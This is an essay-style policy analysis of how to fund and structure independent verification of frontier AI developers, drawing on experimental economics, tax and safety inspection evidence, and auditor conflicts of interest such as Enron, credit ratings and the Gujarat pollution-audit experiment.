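In 2006 the economists Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published an experiment in which 84 players, in sets of 12, played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group whose members could not. After each round, all the players saw both groups' results.

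Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) report the original figures alongside their own in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. In the first round, only 37% of players chose the group with sanctions. By the last round 93% did, and they contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other group. They also earned more, with 51 tokens compared with 42.

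Players in the group with sanctions earned less than the others at first but more later. In the early rounds, they earned about 37 tokens a round and the others about 43, partly because punishment costs both the person who gives it and the person who receives it. After the fifth round, they averaged 47 and the others 41.

The original abstract, quoted on Giberson's blog (2006), describes an "initial aversion" to sanctions, but this part of the result has not replicated well. Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly, with 1,008 players in seven European countries, and found that between 53% and 69% chose sanctions in the first round. Players did again move towards sanctions later, and by the last round the share in the group with sanctions ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich. Five of the seven laboratories met every criterion that the researchers had set in advance.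 In Oxford and Warsaw, sanctions raised contributions but did not raise earnings by a statistically significant amount.

People can join a group with sanctions without paying to enforce them, however. Only about a fifth of the high contributors paid to punish low contributors, and the rest benefited from the threat of punishment. A legislature could similarly welcome outside checks on AI but leave philanthropists to pay for them.

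The players also could not tell who had punished them. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) notes earlier evidence that punishment by fellow players can repay its cost if the game lasts long enough and nobody can retaliate. A developer knows which evaluator has criticized it, so it could retaliate.

### Paying for police in advance

Verification is more like a police force than like players punishing each other, because someone has to hire the staff before anyone knows whether there is a violation. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared the two arrangements with 100 players in groups of five.

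A player could contribute €0.50 to a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 3.1, or stay out of the game and take a guaranteed €0.40. Before learning what the others had done, each player could also pay €0.50 for what the experimenters called "police". Anyone who had failed to contribute then lost €1 for every player who had paid. In some groups, players could instead wait to see who had contributed and pay €0.50 to fine a particular type of offender €1. Eight groups had both options.

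At first, only players who failed to contribute to the pot faced a fine, and few players paid for the police. After ten rounds, the experimenters extended the fine to players who contributed to the pot but not to the police. If four players paid for the police, a fifth who refused would now save €0.50 but lose €4. In the eight groups where players could both pay for the police and punish each other individually, a majority paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared.

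This stability cost the players money. If everyone contributes to the pot, each player earns €1.05 a round when nobody pays for police and €0.55 when everyone does, even though there is nobody left to fine. Where police were the only option, actual earnings fell by about a third after the new fine took effect. The players would have been better off if they had all abandoned the police, but no individual could afford to stop paying first.

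Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police expensive, partly to test whether players would choose a stable arrangement over a profitable one, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about real police or auditors. The effect of fining non-payers is more relevant. A voluntary fund for verifying AI developers would probably attract too little money, while a compulsory one could last even if it became wasteful. But the experimenters imposed that fine themselves, so their results do not show that players would have voted for it.

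### Voting on enforcement at different prices

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran let people vote in *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (2011; final version published in 2014). In the main experiment, 260 students in Copenhagen played in groups of five. Each player received 20 points a round, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group put into a shared pot. Each player would earn 40 points if everyone contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed.

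The groups could buy a formal scheme that automatically fined players for each point they kept. Everyone paid a fixed fee for the scheme every round, whether or not anybody broke the rule. The fee was either 2 or 8 points (10% or 40% of the potential gain from cooperation). The fine was either large enough to make contributing profitable for a selfish player or too small. The table gives the results of the first vote between each scheme and no sanctions.

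| Scheme | Fee per round | Fine per point kept | Earnings if every player is selfish | Groups that chose it over no sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, with a deterrent fine | 2 | 0.8 | 38 | Over 70% |
| Cheap, with a weak fine | 2 | 0.4 | 10 | Nearly 60% |
| Expensive, with a deterrent fine | 8 | 0.8 | 32 | Under 20% |
| Expensive, with a weak fine | 8 | 0.4 | 4 | Under 10% |

Without sanctions, selfish players would contribute nothing and earn 20 points. Groups of such players would buy a deterrent fine at either price and reject a weak one. The actual groups' choices depended much more on the price than on whether the fine was large enough to deter.

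The third row is weaker evidence than it appears that people turn down enforcement that would benefit them, because groups that rejected the expensive scheme lost almost nothing. The theory assumes that players contribute nothing without enforcement, but these players typically contributed more than 11 of their 20 points, which left each of them with about 31 points. The deterrent fine raised contributions to about 19 points, which left each player with 39 points before the fee and 31 after it. The cheap scheme would have left each player with 37 points after the fee, and most groups bought it.

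How much enforcement is worth paying for depends on how people behave without it. The record of the White House commitments suggests that AI developers do part of what they promise without outside checks. A verification program should get credit only for the compliance it adds and the faults it finds that the developer had missed.

Many groups chose the cheap scheme with a weak fine, but it raised contributions by too little, on average, to cover its cost. By the second vote on it, the share of groups choosing it had fallen by about 14 percentage points, to a little over 40%. A customer or legislature might make the same mistake by paying for an audit that is cheap but too shallow to change a developer's behavior.

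The groups also voted on whether to let players punish each other directly. About 80% rejected this the first time, but between half and two thirds accepted it when they voted again after 12 more rounds. Experience improved their choices modestly. In the first three votes, 53% of groups picked the option that earned more on average, and in the last three 65% did. Many of the differences in earnings were small, so some groups that picked the worse option lost little.

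Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *State or Nature?*, let players design the formal scheme and found that such schemes were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost. Both experiments suggest that people object more to the fixed fee than to being subject to enforcement. Most of the cost of verification is also fixed, since assessors draw salaries whether or not they find a violation.

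### Voters who underrate the effect of a rule

Voters may also turn down a rule because they misjudge what it will do. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) argue in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* that people see the direct costs and benefits of a new policy but underestimate how much it will change other people's behavior. They would then oppose a policy with a direct cost even if the change in behavior made them better off overall. In the laboratory, most subjects voted against such policies, which would have helped them cooperate.

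Suppose each player in the four-player game currently contributes $10 and so earns $26. An enforcement scheme would cost each player $2 and lead everyone to contribute the full $20, leaving them with $30 each. A voter who mistakenly assumes that contributions will stay at $10 expects to earn at most $24 and votes no.

This mistake could easily affect decisions about AI. Voters can see what an audit requirement costs, but they may overlook the improvements developers would make to their safeguards before the auditors arrived. People can also make the opposite mistake. A legislator who assumed that developers take no precautions without audits and every precaution with them would overestimate the program's value, just as the standard theory did for the expensive scheme in Copenhagen.

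Players in the 2006 experiment could correct their mistakes by watching the other group's earnings. Voters deciding on a new law can't make this comparison unless another country or state has tried the law first.

### When control backfires

There may also be good reasons to choose trust. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one player, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal, who could first set a minimum that the agent had to meet. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who did less saw it as a sign of distrust. Most principals set no minimum, according to *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier version of the paper.

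The effect on the principal's earnings did not simply rise or fall with the strictness of the minimum. In a made-up example, six of ten agents would willingly do 30 units of work with no minimum and the other four would do none, for an average of 18. If a minimum of 5 offended the six into doing only 15 and made the other four do 5, the average would fall from 18 to 11. If everyone just met a minimum of 20, the average would rise from 18 to 20.

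Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Other economists ran the low and medium minimums three more times, with 364 subjects, and mostly found small hidden costs of control. But when they asked subjects how control would affect their motivation in imaginary workplaces, the answers resembled those in the original study. People may therefore overestimate how much control reduces their motivation. Two further experiments reproduced the drop in effort, and in one it disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides.

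A developer's managers are unlikely to abandon a profitable safeguard because they feel distrusted, but employees who feel distrusted could become less cooperative. Engineers, for example, may answer only the questions assessors ask. A requirement that covers every developer should cause less resentment than one aimed at a single company, although the experiments did not test this.

People can also punish too much. Markussen and colleagues ran extra sessions with 75 students in which the experimenters, not the players, chose the rules. In six groups that had to use punishment by fellow players, contributions averaged 14.8 points, which would have given each player 34.8 points a round before punishment. Players earned only 22.7 because punishment used up about 12 points each. In four comparable groups that had voted for the same rule, punishment used up only about 3 points per player, and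 contributions were higher. The difference is large, though there were few groups. In the main experiment, players who had been punished for contributing little also became more likely to punish others, a sign of revenge.

*Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* reports an experiment with 246 university students in which the problem was too little enforcement. Without robust verification, competition led sellers to promise too much. This setting is closer to the market for AI safety claims than a public goods game is. But the paper leaves costly and imperfect enforcement to future research, so it does not show whether buyers would pay for checks that sometimes fail.

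### Public support for AI oversight

Surveys about AI measure what people approve of, and approving is much easier than paying. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI and 86% favored mandatory independent safety standards for developers, even if that slowed AI development. They also cite a 2025 survey by Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs). In that survey, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, 70% called them an important first step, and 56% would trust independent experts to develop the guardrails.

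Fathom has an interest in the idea, so its figures call for some caution, but Quinnipiac's support the same conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues describe a third survey, in which respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI or where existing oversight was too weak. That suggests some people would support a narrower program than the headline figures imply.

None of these questions includes a price. Quinnipiac's comes closest because it mentions slower development, but a respondent who already thinks AI is moving too fast would count that as a benefit. A better test would offer a specific program at a specific cost, such as a tax or a higher subscription price, and vary the amount between respondents. Even then, people tend to be more generous in surveys than when they have to pay.

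The United States has roughly 130 million households, so the $139 million estimate for ten teams at each of five developers comes to about $1 per household a year. The $660 million estimate, which assumes heavy computing, comes to about $5. It seems unlikely that most people who want mandatory safety standards would refuse to pay $1 for them. Getting Congress to prioritize the program is probably harder, since few voters will notice whether Congress funds it.

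### From students to legislatures and boards

The experiments give little evidence that people generally prefer trust to enforcement. Players often reject enforcement that is expensive or unfamiliar, and many accept it once they have seen it work. This is a reason to start with trials whose results legislators can see. The trials would have to outlast an early period of losses like the one in the 2006 experiment.

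Legislators will get much weaker feedback than the players did. A player learned within minutes whether enforcement had raised her earnings, but a year without a disaster looks the same to a legislator whether an audit prevented one or was unnecessary. Legislators also spend other people's money, so their choices depend on which voters and companies will reward them.

The players who paid for enforcement shared in its benefits, but much of the benefit of verifying a developer goes to people outside the company. A board that cared only about profit would still pay for a thorough audit if customers, insurers or the law made it costly not to have one. Similarly, the players in Traulsen's experiment seldom paid for the police until refusing became more expensive than paying.

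## Whether public agencies spend too little on inspection

A public agency spends too little on inspection if spending one more dollar would bring society more than a dollar of benefit. A high average return doesn't prove this. Suppose an agency inspects three factories at $10,000 each, and the visits prevent $100,000, $20,000 and $5,000 of harm. Together, the visits prevent more than $4 of harm for each dollar spent, yet the third costs twice as much as it saves.

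An agency with enough money can also spend it badly. Plumley, writing about tax enforcement, argues that the last dollar spent on each program, from audits of large corporations to help for taxpayers, should bring the same benefit. If it doesn't, the agency can do more good by moving money between programs, without a larger budget.

### Why revenue is not the benefit

Tax agencies have the best data because every audit ends with a recorded sum, but that sum can be a misleading measure of the audit's value to society. If an audit makes someone pay $10,000 in overdue tax, the money moves from the taxpayer to the government. Society as a whole is no richer, and it has used up the auditor's time.

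*The Optimal Size of a Tax Collection Agency* (Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 1985) uses a simple model to work out the real benefit of tax enforcement. Tax evasion is a gamble, since some people get away with it and others pay penalties. If enforcement reduces evasion, the government can raise the same revenue with less of this risk, which leaves people better off. The agency should grow until its last dollar reduces the burden of that risk by a dollar. In the paper's made-up example, an agency that instead grew until its last dollar brought in a dollar of tax would spend about 19% too much. Slemrod and Yitzhaki were responding partly to the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), who had told Congress that each extra dollar for his agency could return ten.

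An AI regulator that counted its fines as a benefit would make the same mistake. The benefit is the harm that inspections prevent.

### Returns to American tax audits

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the best evidence that an agency does too little checking. It uses internal IRS records on about 710,000 in-person audits of individual tax returns for 2010 through 2014. The average audit cost $6,418, including managers, training, offices and computers. The hours auditors spent on each case made up only about a fifth of that cost. The average audit initially brought in $2.17 per dollar spent.

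Boning and colleagues estimated the return on extra audits by studying a period of cuts, when the share of tax returns the IRS audited fell from 0.92% for 2010 to 0.56% for 2014. If the IRS had cut its least productive audits first, the remaining ones should have brought in more revenue per dollar of auditors' wages. That revenue hardly changed, going from $11.00 to $11.20, so the lost audits were apparently about as productive as the rest. Extra audits would also cost less than the average audit, because about 27% of costs, such as headquarters, would stay the same.

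Audits also affect what people pay later. The IRS audits a small random sample of taxpayers for research, and Boning and colleagues compared these taxpayers with similar people outside the sample. A random audit brought in $1,026 at first. The audited people then paid about $300 more a year than the others for up to 14 years, and these extra payments were worth 3.2 times the initial sum. The table shows the revenue per dollar spent for different income groups.

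| Taxpayer's income | Average audit, initial revenue | Extra audit, initial revenue | Extra audit, with later payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $0.96 | $1.31 | About $5 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $2.18 | $2.99 | About $12 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | $3.20 | $4.35 | About $18, if deterrence is the same |
| Top 0.1% | $6.29 | $8.63 | About $36, if deterrence is the same |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are uncertain because the random sample was too small to measure later payments precisely for the top 1%.

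By Slemrod and Yitzhaki's reasoning, even a return of $12 doesn't show that the IRS should do more audits, so Boning and colleagues compared audits with raising tax rates. For each dollar the IRS spends on auditing people in the 90th to 99th percentile, those people pay $12.48 more in tax and bear about $0.50 in other costs, such as accountants' fees and lost time. The government keeps $11.48 after paying for the audit, so raising one dollar this way costs taxpayers $12.98 / $11.48 = $1.13. Raising it through higher tax rates on high earners costs them closer to $1.50 or $2, because higher rates also discourage activities such as work. More audits and slightly lower rates could therefore raise the same money at less cost, which is fairly strong evidence that the IRS spends too little on audits.

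### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

A safety inspection brings in little money, so researchers measure its benefit in injuries prevented. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

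Levine (2012) told Congress that the decline in injuries after inspections seemed to last at least five years. The researchers used insurance claims because companies' own injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often make companies keep better logs, which can make it look as if the inspection caused more injuries. AI developers might likewise report more incidents after an audit only because they had started recording them properly.

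Levine estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. He assumed these costs fell by 26%, as the insurance costs did. If they fell by only 9.4%, the saving would be about $83,000. The inspections had no detectable effect on employment, payroll or sales, though the estimate for sales is compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

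A larger trial of federal inspections, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010, had a weaker result. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The true effect of an inspection may be larger, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces were not inspected and about a quarter of those not selected later were. Arnold Ventures estimates that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries.

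The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost about $1,400 on this estimate and $4,250 on the lower one. Both figures look like good value, although they exclude what employers spent to comply. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where a visit would help most.

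### Doubling pollution inspections in Gujarat

More inspections can also achieve very little. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for a random group of plants from a sample of 960. The experiment studied government inspectors, while a related one in Gujarat studied private auditors.

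The regulator cited the plants in this group for violations more than twice as often as the others. Yet it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, and compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one visit a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers' model suggests that inspections chosen this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

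As the deterrence condition implies, doubling the number of visits does little at a plant that expects no serious penalty. The regulator may still have had too little money. Duflo and colleagues found that it knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Extra money might therefore have done more good spent on measuring equipment than on more visits.

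Random selection is still useful for learning how common violations are, and an agency can combine it with targeting by giving riskier companies a higher chance of a visit.

### Why budgets can stay low when returns are high

Each member of the public gains a little from inspection, while a few organized companies bear much of the cost. A worker who avoids an injury because of an inspection will probably never know it, so she has no reason to thank the legislator who voted to fund it. The inspected company knows what the inspection cost, and its trade association can lobby against future ones.

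The savings also tend to go to other budgets. The safety agency pays for its inspectors, but employers, insurers and workers get most of the benefit. Tax audits bring money to the Treasury, but when Congress sets the IRS's annual funding, its budget rules generally don't count the expected revenue as an offset. An agency can therefore appear to be only an expense even when its work saves or raises more money than it costs.

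Voters may make the problem worse. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Voters can see a relief check after a flood, but not the damage that a levee prevented. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in damage.

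Politicians may also underestimate how much voters value preparedness, according to research described in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. The two findings are compatible, since people can support preparedness when asked and still not base their vote on it. People who support AI safety standards in polls may likewise not vote on that basis.

The IRS shows how unstable an inspection budget can be. Its funding fell by about a fifth after inflation between 2010 and 2018. In 2022 Congress gave it roughly $80 billion over ten years, more than half of it for enforcement, and the next year began taking some of it back. According to Equitable Growth's *Doubling down on cuts to the IRS is bad*, the budget deal for fiscal 2024 sped up a $10 billion cut to enforcement, despite evidence that audits of high-income people bring in more than they cost.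 But many voters dislike tax collectors, so opposition to the IRS may be a poor guide to how voters would treat AI inspectors.

A disaster can briefly overcome these obstacles, as the Enron scandal did for the oversight of financial auditors and the Hugging Face break-in may be doing for AI. CAISI's budget had been flat for three years before the break-in, and the new interest could fade after a few years without another incident.

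### When more money is the wrong answer

The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials tend to seek larger budgets because these bring them status and influence. An agency's own estimate of its returns therefore deserves some suspicion, especially if it gives an average return or counts revenue as a benefit.

A larger budget can also pay for more poorly targeted inspections. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it doesn't know taxpayers' race when it selects returns. If the IRS chose more audits the same way, this disparity would affect more people. Audits focused more on business income and less on whether people could claim dependents would cost more each, but would find more unpaid tax.

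The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing workplaces only by their reported injury rates sends federal inspectors to many companies that already follow the rules and misses dangerous ones that underreport injuries or have not yet had a serious accident. An agency that chose which AI developers to inspect by their reported incidents would tend to punish honest reporting.

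Inspections also impose costs on the people inspected. For tax audits, this burden is $0.50 for each dollar of public spending, which is small compared with a return of $12. But audits of taxpayers in the bottom half of the income distribution initially bring in only about a dollar for each dollar spent. If these audits didn't also make people pay more later, the government would gain almost nothing while the taxpayers lost time and money. An AI developer also has to spend staff time on its assessors, so an audit that finds nothing and deters nothing is expensive for both sides.

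### Applying the evidence to frontier AI

None of these dollar returns applies directly to frontier AI. Researchers can add up tax bills and injury claims, but nobody can measure how much harm an audit of an AI developer prevented. The worst harms are also very rare. The federal trial covered 13,251 workplaces and was still barely large enough to distinguish a 3% fall in injuries from chance. Five developers might go decades without a catastrophe whether or not anyone inspected them, so a similar trial couldn't show whether inspections prevent one.

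The Gujarat result is more relevant because it concerns the quality of inspections. CAISI could double the number of tests it runs and still achieve little if the tests missed the important faults or nobody acted on the results. When an agency can visit every company, choosing which ones to visit matters less, and the harder choice is which systems and claims to examine at each.

The lasting effect of tax audits is encouraging but may not carry over to audits of AI developers. People's tax affairs often change slowly, so a lesson from one audit can stay useful for years. A developer may replace its models several times a year, and the next model may not include a safeguard that an auditor made the developer fix. Improvements to record-keeping or to the way a company approves releases would probably last longer.

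The political explanations apply fairly well to AI, since the benefits of safer AI are spread across the public and are mostly invisible. But not every AI company opposes inspection; OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. Companies that already pay for careful testing may want the law to make their rivals pay for it too.

An agency could roughly estimate what its last dollar achieves by tracking the faults its assessors find. If they kept finding serious faults in further weeks of work like METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, more spending would probably be worthwhile. If they found only trivial ones, the agency should move them to another system. It should also examine some systems at random, as the IRS does with tax returns, to learn how many faults it is missing. Agencies seem likely to be spending too little, since public budgets like CAISI's are small and work like METR's finds faults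 cheaply, but this judgment is based on a few cases and not on measured returns.

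## What happens when the developer chooses and pays the auditor

Spending more on verification does little good if the verifiers have a reason to be lenient with the developer. In an auditee-pays arrangement, the developer chooses and pays the verifier, much as companies hire their own financial auditors. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier developers also largely control what evaluators assess and what the public can read. Control over each of these decisions lets the developer reward leniency, often without anyone intending to deceive.

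### How a lenient auditor wins the work

Suppose a developer wants an auditor to confirm that its safeguards block dangerous questions about biology. One firm asks to see every test log, while a rival will accept a summary. The developer may pick the rival only because it is faster and cheaper, but the losing firm still learns to ask for less next time.

The developer and the auditor then agree on the scope and the fee. If the audit covers only the developer's chatbot, the auditor can truthfully report that the safeguards work there without testing the version that businesses build into their own products. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company technically keep a commitment without fulfilling its purpose. A low flat fee also discourages thorough investigation, because every extra day of work reduces the auditor's profit.

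Most of an auditor's evidence comes from the developer. If a log is missing, the auditor can either accept a manager's explanation or insist on seeing the log, which may delay a release. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, but that is hard to do when the company is the auditor's client.

The developer reads the auditor's draft before publication. It may spot factual errors or details that would help criminals, but it can also press for gentler wording. For example, it might ask the auditor to replace "the safeguard failed in 12 of 100 attempts" with "the safeguard blocked most attempts", which is also true. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping a record of the developer's objections and the auditor's answers.

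Finally, the developer decides whether to hire the auditor again. An auditor that cares only about profit will report a serious fault if

p × L > k × V.

Here V is the profit the auditor expects from the developer's future business, and k is how much a harsh report reduces the auditor's chance of getting that business. L is what the auditor would lose if someone exposed it as lenient, and p is the chance of exposure. Suppose the auditor expects $1 million in profit from this developer over the next five years, and a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the client by 30 percentage points. A harsh report would then cost the auditor $300,000 in expected profit. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the auditor has a financial reason to be strict only if exposure would cost it more than $6 million.

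Many auditors would report the fault anyway. But if clients move from strict auditors to lenient ones, audits will become more lenient on average, even if no auditor changes its behavior.

### Consulting, shares and jobs

Auditors often also sell advice. If the auditor in the example also expected $5 million in profit from advising the developer, a harsh report would cost it $1.8 million on average. Being exposed for leniency would then have to cost the auditor more than $36 million to keep it strict.

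Individual assessors can also have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors may own shares in a developer, receive bonuses that depend on its financial performance, or take a job there later. Such ties are likely to be common in AI because many experts have worked for developers, and developers often hire evaluators away.

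Former employees of a private company may have to wait to sell their shares, so they can't always do so before auditing it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. Kalkar and colleagues favor a stricter rule that excludes anyone who owns such shares or has an immediate family member who does.

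The usual remedy for job moves between developers and auditors is a cooling-off period, during which people who leave a developer cannot audit it and auditors cannot join a developer they have examined. If a long period would exclude too many of the few qualified people, Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit.

### Enron and the credit ratings

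The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. It is unclear from this case how much the consulting fees influenced Andersen, since it would also have lost its audit fee if Enron had dismissed it.

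Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and created a board to oversee auditors. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this requirement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no law anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

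Credit ratings had a similar problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid rating agencies to grade them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on these grades and bought securities full of risky mortgages, which lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

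When banks shop for the best grade, the published grades are inflated even if every rating agency is honest. Suppose three agencies put a security's risk of failure at 1%, 2% and 3%. If the bank always publishes only the lowest estimate, investors will think its securities are safer than they are. A developer that hired several evaluators and published only the most favorable report would mislead its customers in the same way.

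There is also some evidence that agencies adjusted their grades to please clients. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. An agency then presumably had less to lose by giving a low grade, but banks could still choose who graded them.

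### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat created India's first system of private environmental audits. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to take air and water samples and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports, but regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so some auditors presumably skipped measurements.

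Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants and randomly assigned each an auditor that it had to use. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool raised for the study. Teams from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat readings are called back-checks.

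In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too.

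When plants chose their auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

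The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some remained, since 39% of the particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation is a unit based on how much readings normally vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, with considerable uncertainty, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says the experiment cut both air and water pollutants by 28%, which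 makes the effect sound broader than it was. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also had a large effect on the average, and limiting their influence shrinks the overall reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was ready to act on them.

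Duflo and colleagues cannot determine how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them and the study had too few plants to test them separately. The changes also depend on each other. An auditor who faced no back-checks could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Plants could keep looking for lenient auditors if auditors weren't randomly assigned, and an assigned auditor couldn't afford to take the samples without an adequate fee.

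The accuracy bonus seems to have helped, since the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when it began, but another change that year might explain the rise. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for any one part. An AI auditing scheme that paid auditors from a pool but let developers choose them, or never rechecked their work, could achieve much less.

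Some AI audits would be harder to recheck. A second evaluator could rerun a test on an AI model if the developer kept the same version available, but would struggle to recheck an auditor's judgment that managers had been candid in interviews.

The researchers estimate the new arrangement's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Gujarat's regulator later adopted much of the arrangement. 3ie (2019), which supported the research, says the changes included random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence who audits which plant. The plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, but no longer choose the auditor.

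### The case for letting developers choose and pay

The best argument for letting developers choose and pay their auditors is speed. A developer can sign a contract with an auditor this month, while Gujarat's regulator approved its audit reform in 2012 but didn't introduce it until 2015. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and small to support the field. If the alternative is no audit for three years, an audit that the developer pays for may well be worth having, provided readers know who chose the auditor.

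Having developers pay raises money quickly, but it may not raise enough. Gujarat's plants paid about 60% of what a proper audit cost. Frontier developers are far richer, but they too have little reason to pay for extra weeks of work that might uncover a fault. Temporary arrangements can also become hard to replace once auditors depend on the income, so Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026.

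Supporters also argue that an auditor with a reputation to lose will be honest. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 17 audit firms hired by the Gujarat plants they audited. Fifteen of the firms reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, although the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The best firms showed no measurable bias, and the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations.

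An audit firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Its clients also faced 22% fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to convince the regulator that they were clean. A developer that is confident in its safeguards might hire a strict auditor for the same reason, while a developer with something to hide would look for a lenient auditor. Reputation kept a few honest auditors in business in Gujarat, but most plants had little reason to hire them.

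Valuable reputations did not prevent the failures at Andersen and the rating agencies. Reputation may matter more in AI, where there are few auditors and the press watches them closely, but an auditor's reputation suffers only if someone discovers its mistakes. That is less likely when nobody else can see the developer's records.

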